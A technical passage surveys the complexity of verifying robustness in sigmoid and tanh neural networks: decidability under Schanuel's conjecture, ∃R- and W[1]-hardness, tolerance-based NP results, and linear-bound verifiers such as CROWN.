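The two-layer example shows how the conjecture would help. Take z₁ = 1 and z₂ = σ(1), which are linearly independent over the rationals because σ(1) is irrational. The conjecture then implies that at least two of the numbers 1, σ(1), e and exp(σ(1)) are algebraically independent. Since 1 is rational and σ(1) = e/(1 + e) is determined by e, those two must be e and exp(σ(1)). Any expression built from them by ordinary arithmetic is then 0 only if it simplifies to 0 as a formula, which a computer can check with algebra. Without the conjecture, an expression might equal 0 even though its formula does not simplify to 0. Mathematicians have not even proved that exp(e) is irrational.

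### One hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer, *Verisig* avoids the conjecture by removing the exponentials. In the example above, replacing exp(−x) with y turns the condition f(x) > 0 into

y² − y > 0.15 · (1 + y)(1 + y²),

which Tarski's original algorithm can handle. In general, the proof multiplies the weights into the hidden layer by a common denominator d₀, so that they become whole numbers, and divides the inputs by d₀ to compensate. It then introduces a variable yⱼ = exp(−xⱼ/d₀) for each input. The exponential of a weighted sum becomes a product of whole-number powers of these variables, multiplied by exp(−b) for the bias. A negative power of yⱼ becomes a positive power of another variable zⱼ, with the equation yⱼzⱼ = 1.

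The theorem assumes that exp(b) is rational for every hidden bias b, and that exp(α/d₀) and exp(β/d₀) are rational for every input interval [α, β]. This is a severe restriction for exact verification, although the paper calls it mild because arbitrarily small changes to the network's parameters can satisfy it. By Lindemann's theorem, exp(q) is irrational for every nonzero rational q. If biases and endpoints are rational, as they are in any stored network, the paper's theorem covers only zero biases and intervals that consist of the single point 0. Changing the parameters slightly does not help when there is a tie, because even the smallest change can turn the tie into a violation.

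Removing the assumption does not require Schanuel's conjecture. If D is a common denominator for all the biases and rescaled endpoints, and t = exp(1/D), then every irrational constant in the problem is a whole-number power of t. Tarski's method eliminates all the other variables and leaves a combination of conditions of the form p(t) = 0 or p(t) > 0, where each p is a polynomial with integer coefficients. Because t is transcendental, p(t) is 0 only if all the coefficients of p are 0. Otherwise, computing t to enough digits determines the sign of p(t). Exact verification over an ℓ∞ ball is therefore decidable for networks with one hidden layer of logistic units and rational weights and biases.

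The same argument covers any input region described by linear inequalities, since these also become conditions on products of powers. It does not cover the Euclidean ball, because Euclidean distance involves squares of the original inputs, and those inputs are logarithms of the new variables.

This algorithm is far too slow to use. Bollig gives a doubly exponential running time for deciding real arithmetic with multiplication, and the polynomials here can have enormous degrees. *Verisig* takes d₀ to be the product of all the denominators. For 100 weights with two decimal places each, this product can have 201 digits, although the least common denominator, which is at most 100, would work just as well.

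The substitution fails with a second hidden layer because the first layer's outputs become ratios of polynomials in the new variables, and the second layer takes exponentials of those ratios.

### Would an exact verifier solve Tarski's problem?

An algorithm for Tarski's problem would be enough for verification, but verification might be easier. Isac and colleagues showed that for one set of activation functions it is not. Their set consists of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function called NLReLU,

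τ(x) = ln(1 + max(0, x)).

One theory contains all true statements about the reals with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. The other allows multiplication only by fixed rational numbers and has σ, tanh and τ in place of the exponential function. ReLU needs no symbol of its own, because its two cases are linear. A verification query is an existential statement in the second theory, namely that some inputs and outputs fit the network and satisfy a given combination of linear conditions.

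To translate a query into the language of exponentials, Isac and colleagues replace each activation with an equation.

| Activation | Equation with exponentials |
|---|---|
| y = σ(x) | (exp(x) + 1) · y = exp(x) |
| y = tanh(x) | (exp(x) + exp(−x)) · y = exp(x) − exp(−x) |
| y = τ(x) | exp(y) = 1 + max(0, x) |

The translation in the other direction is harder, partly because a verifier handles only existential questions, whereas Tarski's problem includes statements in which "for all" and "there is" alternate. The theory with the exponential function is model-complete, which means that every formula in it has an equivalent existential one. But Isac and colleagues know of no algorithm that finds the equivalent formula, so they cannot use this result to produce a question they can give the verifier.

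They get around this with a result of Macintyre and Wilkie on a third theory, which replaces the exponential function with

e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)).

The exponent always lies between 0 and 1. For this theory, an algorithm can find an existential formula equivalent to any given formula, and a decision procedure for this theory would also yield one for the theory with the full exponential function. Isac and colleagues therefore only need to express existential formulas about multiplication and e(x) as verification queries.

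They start with the logarithm. A network cannot run an activation backwards, but a query can introduce an unknown a and require σ(a) = x. For x between 0 and 1, they use three unknowns:

- σ(a) = x, which gives a = ln(x) − ln(1 − x);
- tanh(b) = x, which gives 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x);
- c = τ(x), which gives c = ln(1 + x).

Everything in the combination a − 2b + c cancels except ln(x). For example, at x = ½, a = 0, 2b ≈ 1.099 and c ≈ 0.405, which gives ln(½) ≈ −0.693. For x above 1, τ(x − 1) is already ln(x).

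Logarithms can express multiplication, since for positive numbers r = pq exactly when ln(r) = ln(p) + ln(q). Zero and negative numbers are handled as separate cases. The equation y = e(x) becomes ln(y) · (1 + x²) = 1. Every existential formula of the third theory can therefore be written as a verification query, so a verifier that always stopped with the correct answer would solve Tarski's problem.

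Tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, so one could drop it from the set without losing anything. The proof does rely on NLReLU, which it uses for ln(1 + x). Isac and colleagues state that this direction currently requires NLReLU and that removing it is a goal, so they do not show that sigmoid units alone are enough. Their queries are also more general than robustness questions, because they can combine many conditions on inputs and outputs. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an exact verifier for robustness alone would solve Tarski's problem.

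### Hardness for the existential theory of the reals

One can also compare exact verification with the class ∃R, which consists of the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃R contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. An ∃R-hard problem can be in NP only if NP = ∃R.

*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a compendium of such problems, credits Wurm's *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (2023) with results on exact verification. The compendium defines the problem as deciding whether a network maps some point of one polytope to a point of another. It describes this problem as ∃R-hard for "many common non-linear activation functions" but does not name them. Isac and colleagues mention a similar result for functions such as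 the Gaussian and arctan. Neither account specifies whether the results cover sigmoid and tanh.

A short reduction from the problem ETR-INV shows that the question is ∃R-hard for both. ETR-INV is the problem of deciding whether a set of equations of the forms X = 1, X + Y = Z and XY = 1 has a solution with every variable between ½ and 2. Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow proved it ∃R-complete in their work on guarding art galleries. The reduction needs logistic units only for XY = 1, since linear conditions on the outputs can express everything else.

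Give each variable X an input a, and represent it as

X = (1 + 8σ(a))/4,

which can take any value between ¼ and 9/4. Add one more input L and require σ(L) = 9/10, which forces L = ln(9). Adding L to a multiplies σ(a)/(1 − σ(a)) by 9, and so

σ(a + L) = 9σ(a)/(1 + 8σ(a)).

It follows that 4 − (32/9)·σ(a + L) = 1/X, so the equation XY = 1 can be written as a linear equation between outputs of logistic units. When X = 1, σ(a) is 3/8 and σ(a + L) is 27/32, and the left side is 4 − 3 = 1. The whole system becomes a question about one hidden layer with linear conditions on its outputs, and rescaling gives the same result for tanh. The inputs need no bounds and the hidden units need no biases, so *Verisig*'s substitution turns the question back into one about polynomials. For networks of this kind, exact verification with linear output conditions is ∃R-complete.

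Robustness allows only one violation function, but a second hidden layer can combine the conditions into one. If r is the difference between the two sides of an equation, then σ(1 + r) + σ(1 − r) is largest at r = 0, where it equals 2σ(1). Let f be the sum of σ(1 + r) + σ(1 − r) − 2σ(1) over all the equations. A unit with a constant input can supply the constant terms. The limits on X can also be written as equations. For instance, X = ½ + 4(σ(p) − ½), where p is an extra input between 0 and 3, ensures that X is at least ½. Over a suitable box, f is then never positive, and it reaches 0 exactly when the system has a solution.

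Whether this makes robustness ∃R-hard depends on the convention for ties. If a tie goes to the rival label, finding a violation is ∃R-hard for networks with two hidden layers of logistic units. If a tie keeps the original label, every network in the construction is robust, so the construction does not prove hardness. The NP-hardness proof for logistic networks holds under either convention because its two cases are separated by a margin.

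The reciprocal may also make NLReLU unnecessary for the equivalence with Tarski's problem. Reciprocals yield squares, because v² + v is the reciprocal of 1/v − 1/(v + 1), and squares yield products. Logistic units can therefore express multiplication within any bounded range, and writing each real number as a ratio of two bounded numbers extends this to all reals. The exponent in e(x) is also bounded, so the equation σ(s)·(1 + y) = y can express y = exp(s). If the details of this sketch are correct, sigmoid units alone are enough for the general queries that Isac and colleagues consider.

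### The parallel result for training

Hankala and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for training. The problem is to decide, given an architecture, data and an error threshold, whether some real-valued weights make the total error meet the threshold. For networks that combine sigmoid units with units that pass their input on unchanged, this problem is decidable exactly when Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

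Their proof does not need NLReLU because training already provides multiplication. The proof encodes each unknown number as a weight. When a signal passes through two consecutive edges, the network multiplies it by both weights, so a data point that requires the result to be −1 enforces the equation xy = −1. A single sigmoid unit enforces x = −σ(y), and the remaining constraints are linear.

The reduction requires an error of exactly 0. If the total error only has to be strictly below a threshold, a solution still works after a small enough change to its weights, so a program that tries all rational weights will eventually find a solution if one exists. If none exists, the program never stops. Verification has the same contrast between equations and strict inequalities.

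Hankala and colleagues show that training is undecidable with sine as an activation function. The sine function is zero at evenly spaced points, so formulas that use it can define the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. This argument does not work for sigmoid units. Any set of real numbers definable with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function consists of finitely many points and intervals, a property called o-minimality, so the whole numbers cannot be defined this way.

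### The position in 2026

Recent work has not settled the question. In his 2026 lecture notes, Bollig says the status of Tarski's problem is unknown and presents its equivalence with verification. Bournez and colleagues write that the decidability of exact verification for smooth activations "rests on contested hypotheses", and they study verification with tolerance instead. Schanuel's conjecture is better described as unproved than contested, since number theorists generally expect it to be true.

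Exact verification of deep sigmoid networks is thus NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP or even decidable. Every problem in NP is decidable, so for the queries that Isac and colleagues study, a proof of membership in NP would also solve Tarski's problem. A proof that exact verification is undecidable would refute Schanuel's conjecture.

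## Tolerances and restrictions that change the complexity

Allowing a numerical tolerance removes the ties that make it unclear whether exact verification is decidable. The problem is still NP-hard unless the network or the perturbation ball is also restricted.

### A rounded input as a certificate

In the version with thresholds −δ and −2δ, suppose the maximum of f over the ball is at least −δ and occurs at x*. This input may have infinitely many digits, but a sigmoid network is Lipschitz continuous, so there is a number K such that moving every coordinate by at most r changes f by at most Kr. Rounding x* towards the reference input keeps it in the ball, and if no coordinate moves by more than δ/(4K), f is still at least −1.25δ. A checker can compute f at the rounded input to within δ/4 and accept if the result is at least −1.5δ. If the maximum is below −2δ, every computed result is below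 −1.75δ, so the checker never accepts by mistake. The rounded input is therefore a certificate, and it is short if K does not have too many digits.

Because the slope of σ is never more than ¼, a layer of logistic units multiplies the difference between two inputs by at most a quarter of the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit. For a network with ten hidden layers in which this largest sum is 100, and an output whose absolute weights sum to 1, K is at most 25¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. With δ = 0.001, the certificate needs 18 decimal places per coordinate. K grows exponentially with depth, but its number of digits grows only linearly, and that number also determines how precisely the checker has to evaluate each σ. An appendix to the preprint by Bournez and colleagues treats K as polynomial in the input length. That is false for deep networks, but the argument only needs the number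 of digits to be polynomial.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) use the same idea in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They compute the smallest and largest values of a Lipschitz function of the network's outputs over a set of inputs, and allow each bound an error of ε (here a tolerance, not a radius). Robustness is a special case, for which they give an error of 2ε. A robust network whose largest violation is −ε/2 can receive a bound of +ε/2, so a positive bound does not prove that an adversarial example exists.

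Isac and colleagues cite a claim that this problem, verification with tolerance, is NP-complete for networks with Lipschitz-continuous activations. Sälzer and Lange found a fault in how the hardness proof treats truth values. For logistic units, the one-layer reduction from 3SAT proves hardness instead, since it also works with a tolerance. The claim is also true only of the class as a whole, because the identity function is Lipschitz continuous and networks that use only this activation are linear and easy to verify.

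In complexity theory, the size of a tolerance ε is the number of digits needed to write it. Halving ε adds one bit to the problem and one bit per coordinate to the certificate, and the problem remains in NP even when ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But a search that evaluates the network at evenly spaced inputs needs twice as many points along every coordinate each time ε is halved. It may be fast for ε = 0.01, but its running time is exponential in the number of digits of ε.

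Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proved in 2012 that an algorithm can decide statements about computable functions up to a tolerance if every variable ranges over a bounded interval. For a statement of the form "there is an input such that these inequalities hold", the algorithm determines either that the statement is false or that it becomes true when each inequality may fail by up to δ. If both answers are correct, it may return either. This problem is in NP if a program can compute the functions to any precision in polynomial time, as it can for σ and tanh. The theorem applies to networks of any depth. It doesn't depend on Schanuel's conjecture, because the algorithm never has to prove that two numbers are exactly equal.

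### Six units per layer

In the one-layer reduction, the hidden layer grows with the formula. According to the 2026 preprint by Bournez and colleagues, however, verification with tolerance stays NP-complete even when no hidden layer has more than six units, although the network may be deep.

Their theorem covers every activation function that meets three conditions:

- it is continuous and not a polynomial;
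- at some point it has a continuous derivative that is not zero;
- a program can compute it in polynomial time, along with a Lipschitz constant on any bounded interval.

Sigmoid and tanh qualify, as do ReLU, softplus, arctan and the Gaussian.

The proof first builds a ReLU network with four units per layer that imitates a Turing machine. Two coordinates each store half of the machine's tape in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3, as *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* does for an assignment. The network reads the first digit, then multiplies by 4 to move the next one into its place. One of the two coordinates also holds the machine's state, and a third is working space. An accepting run exists exactly when some input encodes a tape that the machine accepts, so finding such an input is NP-hard.

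The verifier checks every point in a box, but almost none of them encode a tape. No continuous function can send the whole box to valid encodings, because the valid encodings are isolated and a continuous image of a box is connected. The network therefore uses its fourth coordinate to record errors. At each step it checks whether the leading digit is 1 or 3, leaves the coordinate unchanged if it is, and otherwise raises the coordinate to the size of the error. For example, the input ⅛ is 0.02 in base 4, so its leading digit is 0 and the recorded error is ½. The coordinate can never fall, and the region that counts as a violation requires it to be 0.

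Bournez and colleagues then replace the ReLU units with smooth ones. Four units carry the four coordinates forward almost unchanged, which is possible because any smooth curve is nearly straight at small scales. For the logistic function, one can use

4(σ(hx) − ½)/h ≈ x.

With h = 0.01, the error is below 10⁻⁵ for every x between 0 and 1. Two more units approximate the one ReLU in that layer, using a result the preprint takes from earlier work on approximation. Later layers can magnify early errors, so early layers must be more accurate, but the number of extra digits grows only in proportion to the depth.

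The tolerance absorbs the remaining error. If the ReLU network comes within δ of the violation region, and the smooth network differs from it by at most δ/4, the smooth network comes within 1.25δ. If the ReLU network stays more than 2δ away, the smooth one stays more than 1.75δ away. (The preprint limits the error in each coordinate to δ/4. In four dimensions, the Euclidean distance can be twice that, so the limit should be δ/8.)

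The weakest step concerns the ReLU network. The recorded error changes continuously, so some invalid inputs produce an error of less than δ. A proof has to show that none of these inputs can reach an accepting state when the encoded problem has no solution. The main text states without proof that yes and no cases differ by a constant amount. The claim is plausible, since a slightly wrong digit becomes a badly wrong one after the next multiplication by 4. Even if this step failed, the one-layer reduction would still prove hardness for wide networks, and only the limit of six units would be in doubt.

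The construction also covers a network that is applied repeatedly to its own output, such as a controller in a feedback loop. For ReLU networks with four units per layer, the problem's complexity depends on how the limit on repetitions is specified. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is at most polynomial in the input length, complete for nondeterministic exponential time if the limit is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit. With sigmoid units and a tolerance, the polynomial case is also NP-complete, but the binary case is open because the approximation would need exponentially many digits.

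### A small ball around the reference input

Restricting the radius can make verification easy. Dvijotham and colleagues prove this for Euclidean balls and networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, in the paper whose appendix contains the incomplete hardness argument. If the ball is small enough, the gradient of f points in roughly the same direction throughout, and f has only one peak on the ball.

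Let ν be the length of the gradient at the reference input x̄, and let L be a number such that the gradients at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. With the weights into the hidden layer in a matrix W, the paper takes

L = σmax(Wᵀ diag(c)) · σmax(diag(γ) W),

where σmax is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, c lists the output coefficients, and γ bounds the second derivative of each activation. For the logistic function, γ = 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096. The theorem requires

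ε < ν/(2L).

The algorithm starts at x̄, computes the gradient, and jumps to the edge of the ball in that direction. It computes the gradient at the new point, jumps to the edge in the new direction, measured again from x̄, and repeats. Within the ball, the gradient is never shorter than ν − εL. Two points a distance r apart therefore lead to new points at most qr apart, where

q = εL/(ν − εL),

and the condition on ε makes q less than 1. Repeated jumps thus converge to a single point. The maximizer must be that point, because at a maximum on the edge of the ball the gradient points straight outwards. After k jumps the distance to it is at most εqᵏ. The paper instead relies on a theorem by Boris Polyak about smooth functions on small balls.

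As an example, take

f(x) = 2σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) − 1

with the reference input (0, 0), where f is −½. The gradient there is (¼, ¾), so ν ≈ 0.791, and L ≈ 0.385. The theorem covers every radius below 1.03. For ε = 0.5, the algorithm moves to (0.158, 0.474), then (0.144, 0.479), then (0.145, 0.479), and hardly changes after that. The maximum is about −0.115, so the network is robust at this radius.

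The outcome is very different for the one-input network from the first section, f(x) = σ(6x − 3) + 1.05·σ(−6x − 3) − 0.98. The slopes of its two units nearly cancel at the reference input, so ν is only 0.0136, while the larger weights give L ≈ 7.1. The theorem therefore covers only radii below 0.00095, but the nearest adversarial example is almost a thousand times further away, at x = −0.94. Doubling the weights into a hidden layer while keeping its units at the same points on their curves doubles ν and quadruples L, which halves the permitted radius.

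In the hard instances, the permitted radius is almost zero. The network for the seven satisfiable clauses on three variables has a tiny gradient at its reference input, and the condition becomes roughly ε < 10⁻³⁰, whereas the ball in the reduction has radius ½. The two results are therefore compatible. They remain so even though verification is NP-hard for balls of any given radius, because a hard instance for a smaller ball has steeper weights.

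For larger balls, Dvijotham and colleagues replace f with its quadratic approximation at x̄. Maximizing a quadratic function over a Euclidean ball is easy even when the function is not concave, a task known as the trust region problem. The answer differs from the true maximum by at most κε³, where

κ = (1/6) Σₕ η |cₕ| ‖wₕ‖₂³

and η bounds the third derivative of the activation, which is ⅛ for the logistic function. (The semidefinite program that the paper prints for this step limits the trace of a matrix to ε, where it should have ε².) In the two-input example, κ ≈ 0.177. At ε = 0.5, the approximate maximum is −0.105 with an error of at most 0.022, which again proves robustness. In the one-input example κ is 9.2, and at ε = 1 the error bound is several times larger than the whole range of f.

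According to the paper, these results need strong assumptions and do not apply immediately to most practical situations. They concern Euclidean balls, but a similar argument works for the box. If no partial derivative of f changes sign within the box, f is largest at the corner where each input with a positive derivative is at its upper limit and each input with a negative derivative is at its lower limit. In the two-input example, the first partial derivative is ¼ at the center of the box and changes by at most 0.577ε, so the worst input is (ε, ε) for every ε below 0.43.

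### Few inputs

Another way to make verification easier is to keep the number of inputs, d, small. For a box of radius ε and a network with Lipschitz constant K, place a grid in the box so that every point is within δ/K of a grid point. The largest value of f on the grid is then within δ of the true maximum, and the grid has at most

⌈εK/δ⌉ᵈ

points. In the one-input example K is at most 3.075, so a tolerance of 0.001 takes 3,075 evaluations. Ten inputs with the same K would take about 10³⁵.

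Ruan and colleagues choose the points adaptively. For one input, each evaluated point y bounds the rest of the curve, since f(x) cannot exceed f(y) + K|x − y|. Together these bounds form a sawtooth upper bound on f. The algorithm evaluates f where this upper bound is highest, and stops when the bound's peak is within the tolerance δ of the best value found. (The paper describes the equivalent search for a minimum.) Until then, each new point is more than δ/K from its neighbours, so the number of evaluations is at most about 2εK/δ. For several inputs, the algorithm nests one such search inside another, and the numbers of evaluations multiply.

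The paper says that the algorithm's performance does not depend on the size of the network, but K usually does. The paper's constant for a sigmoid layer, ½‖W‖, is twice as large as necessary, which adds a factor of 1,024 over ten layers. The paper also suggests estimating K by multiplying the steepest slope seen so far by a number above 1, but this can invalidate the guarantee. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, the function σ(6x − 3) + σ(−6x − 3) equals 0.953 at both ends, so a search that starts there measures a slope of zero. It would immediately return 0.953 as the minimum, although the function falls to 0.095 in the middle.

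For a fixed number of inputs, grid search takes polynomial time only if εK/δ is polynomial, and K can be exponential because the weights are written in binary. For networks with one hidden layer, a better method does not depend on K. The logistic curve flattens out on both sides, so about 30 straight pieces can approximate it to within 0.001 everywhere, and a steeper unit needs no more pieces. The method replaces each of the n hidden units with p such pieces. The points where the pieces meet define at most np hyperplanes, which divide the input space into O((np)ᵈ) cells. The approximate network is linear on each cell, so a linear program can find its maximum there. If C is the sum of the absolute output weights, p has to be proportional to √(C/δ). For fixed d, verification with tolerance therefore takes polynomial time if C/δ is polynomial, however large the weights into the hidden layer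 are. In the one-input example, about 40 pieces per unit are enough. Making both units a thousand times steeper would not change this number, but it would make the grid a thousand times larger.

This is the sigmoid counterpart of a method for ReLU networks. James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry showed in 2020 that one can verify a ReLU network with one hidden layer in time polynomial in the number of units if the number of inputs is fixed. Each unit has one kink, so n units give n hyperplanes, and no approximation is needed. They proved a similar bound for two-level lattice networks, which combine linear functions by taking minima and then a maximum.

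The number of linear regions grows faster with more layers. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give an upper bound of order n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of n ReLU units. The collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the formula gives about 10⁵¹ regions. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways to choose which units are active, but still far too many to list.

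### The exponent cannot be removed

In these bounds, the number of inputs, d, appears in the exponent. An algorithm that ran in, say, 2ᵈ times a fixed power of the network's size would be much better, since it could handle 15 inputs and thousands of units. Parameterized complexity calls a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this form, with any function of d in place of 2ᵈ. W[1]-hard problems are believed not to have one. The standard example is finding a clique of size k, which is a set of k vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another, with k as the parameter.

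Froese and colleagues study ReLU verification as the problem of deciding whether a network's output is positive anywhere in the input space. They prove that this is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d, even with one hidden layer. Each further hidden layer raises the hardness by one level in a hierarchy that begins with W[1]. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must be at least a constant multiple of d, unless 3SAT can be solved in much less than exponential time. Listing the linear regions is thus close to the best possible method. Approximating the maximum output to within a multiplicative factor does not help, since an algorithm that does so can still distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one.

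The result for one hidden layer carries over to logistic units, and a direct construction proves it with a tolerance. Froese and colleagues start from a version of the clique problem in which the vertices form d groups, and the clique must contain one vertex from each. Number the N vertices in each group from 1 to N. The network has one input xᵢ for each group, between ½ and N + ½, and a whole number stands for the chosen vertex. A pair of steep logistic units with output weights 1 and −1 makes a bump:

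σ(s(t − l)) − σ(s(t − r))

is close to 1 for t between l and r and close to 0 elsewhere. Let V(xᵢ) be a sum of narrow bumps around the numbers 1 to N. For two groups i and j, the combination xᵢ + (N + 1)xⱼ has a different value for every pair of vertices. If N is 4, for example, vertex 2 in group i and vertex 3 in group j give 17, and no other pair does. Let Eᵢⱼ be a sum of bumps around the values that belong to edges of the graph. The network computes

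F(x) = Σᵢ V(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Eᵢⱼ(xᵢ + (N + 1)xⱼ).

This sum has T = d(d + 1)/2 terms, each less than 1 because the bumps in it don't overlap. If the graph has a clique of the required kind, its vertices bring every term close to 1, and F exceeds T − ¼. If it doesn't, at every point at least one term is close to 0, because either some input is not near a whole number or the nearest whole numbers include a pair of vertices without an edge between them. F is then below T − ¾ everywhere. The bumps in V have to be narrow enough to keep xᵢ + (N + 1)xⱼ within ¼ of a whole number, which a width of 1/(4(N + 2)) ensures. The steepness s then grows only slightly faster than N. If N is even, every V is close to 0 at the centre of the box, so the centre can serve as the reference input. If N is odd, adding an unconnected vertex to each group makes it even.

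The number of inputs equals the size of the clique, so verification with tolerance is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs for one hidden layer of logistic units. The same assumption about 3SAT rules out an exponent much smaller than d. In this network C/δ is polynomial, so the method of straight pieces needs an exponent that is only a constant multiple of d. The higher levels that Froese and colleagues reach with more layers don't automatically carry over, because their question concerns the exact sign of the output, and replacing ReLU units with sigmoid ones introduces an error that could change that sign.

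Fixing the number of inputs does not remove the hardness if the depth can grow. For ReLU networks, Froese and colleagues prove NP-hardness with a single input. For sigmoid networks, the construction of Bournez and colleagues has only four inputs because it stores the simulated machine's entire tape in the digits of one number. Grid search does not help there because each step of the machine multiplies a coordinate by 4, so K grows exponentially with the number of steps.

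With one hidden layer, however, verification can stay tractable with many inputs if the rows of the weight matrix W span few dimensions. Every hyperplane in the piecewise-linear method is perpendicular to a row of W. If the rows span only r dimensions, the number of cells is of order (np)ʳ, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

### The smallest perturbation

Robustness can also be measured by the distance to the nearest adversarial example, instead of by checking a fixed radius. Even an estimate within a factor of 2 would be useful. Weng and colleagues studied this problem in 2018 for ReLU networks with n neurons, using the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the changes to all coordinates. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 0.99·ln n unless P equals NP.

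For logistic units, a small addition to the 3SAT network gives a stronger result. That network has an adversarial example within ℓ∞ distance ½ if the formula is satisfiable, and none at any distance if it is not. The addition is one more input x₀, with reference value 0, and a hidden unit that contributes N·σ(k(x₀ − R)) to the output, where N is again the number of variables plus the number of clauses. This unit can change the label by itself, but only when x₀ is close to R. The nearest adversarial example is then within ½ if the formula is satisfiable and at least R − 1 away if it is not.

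R can have as many digits as the translation can produce in polynomial time, so even an approximation guaranteed only to within a factor of a million, or 2ⁿ for a formula with n variables, would solve 3SAT. One hidden layer is enough. The argument also works for the ℓ1 and Euclidean distances because a satisfying assignment is never further than n/2 from the reference input. Wurm's ReLU network also stays below its threshold for all real inputs if the formula is unsatisfiable, so a similar addition would strengthen the ReLU result. The hard instances need a very wide input range. If every input must stay between 0 and 1, as pixels do, one can shrink all the distances by a factor of R, but the weights become R times larger.

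| Setting | Activation | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance δ, any depth | Logistic, tanh | In NP, even if δ has many digits | Gao, Avigad and Clarke; Bournez and colleagues |
| Tolerance, at most six units per layer | Logistic, tanh and most others | NP-complete, according to a preprint | Bournez and colleagues |
| One hidden layer, Euclidean ball with ε < ν/(2L) | Smooth | A simple iteration converges to the maximum | Dvijotham and colleagues |
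| One hidden layer, any Euclidean ball | Smooth | Computable to within κε³ | Dvijotham and colleagues |
| One hidden layer, d inputs | ReLU | Polynomial for fixed d; W[1]-hard in d | Ferlez and Shoukry; Froese and colleagues |
| One hidden layer, d inputs, tolerance | Logistic | Polynomial for fixed d if C/δ is polynomial; W[1]-hard in d | Straight pieces; clique construction |
| Fixed number of inputs, growing depth | ReLU | NP-hard with one input | Froese and colleagues |
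| Fixed number of inputs, growing depth, tolerance | Logistic, tanh | NP-hard with four inputs, according to a preprint | Bournez and colleagues |
| Smallest ℓ1 perturbation | ReLU | NP-hard to find within a factor of 0.99·ln n | Weng and colleagues |
| Smallest perturbation, one hidden layer | Logistic | NP-hard to find within a factor of 2ⁿ, for a formula with n variables | 3SAT network with one added unit |

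## How verifiers handle sigmoid networks in practice

Practical verifiers compute an upper bound on the violation function f and keep tightening it. They stop when the bound falls to 0 or below, when they find an adversarial example, or when time runs out. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published one of the first verifiers for sigmoid networks in 2010. It enclosed the sigmoid curve in small boxes and gave the resulting constraints to a solver. If the solver returned a violation that the real network did not have, the verifier made the boxes smaller and tried again. Katz and colleagues later reported that this approach was limited to about 20 hidden units. CROWN, from 2018, bounds the sigmoid with straight lines instead of boxes. Its successor, α,β-CROWN, combines these linear bounds with branch and bound, and it won the field's annual competition in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

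### Straight lines around the curve

Suppose the weighted sum z that enters a hidden unit lies between l and u. The verifier needs one line above σ and one below it on this interval. The choice of lines depends on the signs of l and u, because σ is convex to the left of 0 and concave to the right.

- If u ≤ 0, the chord between the ends of the curve lies above it, and any tangent lies below it.
- If l ≥ 0, the chord lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it.
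- If the interval contains 0 in its interior, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches the curve somewhere to the right of 0. If it would touch only beyond u, the chord is the upper line. The lower line is constructed in the same way from the right end.

| Interval for z | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | chord, 0.500 + 0.190z | tangent at −1, 0.466 + 0.197z |
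| 0 to 2 | tangent at 1, 0.534 + 0.197z | chord, 0.500 + 0.190z |
| −2 to 2 | touches at 0.917, 0.527 + 0.204z | touches at −0.917, 0.473 + 0.204z |

In the last row, the upper line begins as the straight part of the concave envelope. The envelope then follows the curve, while the verifier's bound continues along the line. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* that using several segments for each unit would make the number of constraints grow exponentially from layer to layer.

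Several tools from around 2020 differ mainly in how they choose these lines. Zhang and colleagues compared three of them on 20 networks by the average radius that each could certify. VeriNet did best on 13 networks and DeepCert on 7, usually by tiny margins, while RobustVerifier, which Wang Lin and colleagues published in 2019, came last on all 20. (Star-set reachability, another method from 2019, instead pushes the whole set of inputs forward through the layers. It can be exact for ReLU units, but has to enclose sigmoid curves too.)

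VeriNet picks the lines that leave the least area between line and curve, but this can give a worse final bound. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed two hidden units with weighted sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so both sums range from −2 to 2. The network is robust if the correct label's lead over its rival is always positive. The close-fitting lines from the table bound the lead between −0.079 and 6.073, which is not enough to prove robustness. Tangents at the two ends of the curve fit much worse in the middle, but they bound the lead between 0.177 and 5.817 and so prove robustness. A close fit in the middle doesn't help when the worst case lies at the end of an interval. At z = 2, the close-fitting upper line is at 0.935, while the curve and its tangent there are both at 0.881.

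The best lines therefore depend on the whole network, and finding them is itself a nonconvex problem. α,β-CROWN starts from reasonable lines and adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent to improve the final bound. Any valid lines give a valid bound, so the bound holds even if the search does not find the best ones.

### From one layer to the next

To bound f from above, a verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each hidden unit with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier repeats this step until it has a linear function of the inputs, which is easy to maximize over a box.

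In the one-input network from the first section, both weighted sums range from −9 to 3, and the upper line for σ on this interval is 0.724 + 0.0804z. If label A has a constant score of 1.1, substituting this line into

f(x) = σ(6x − 3) + 1.05·σ(−6x − 3) − 1.1

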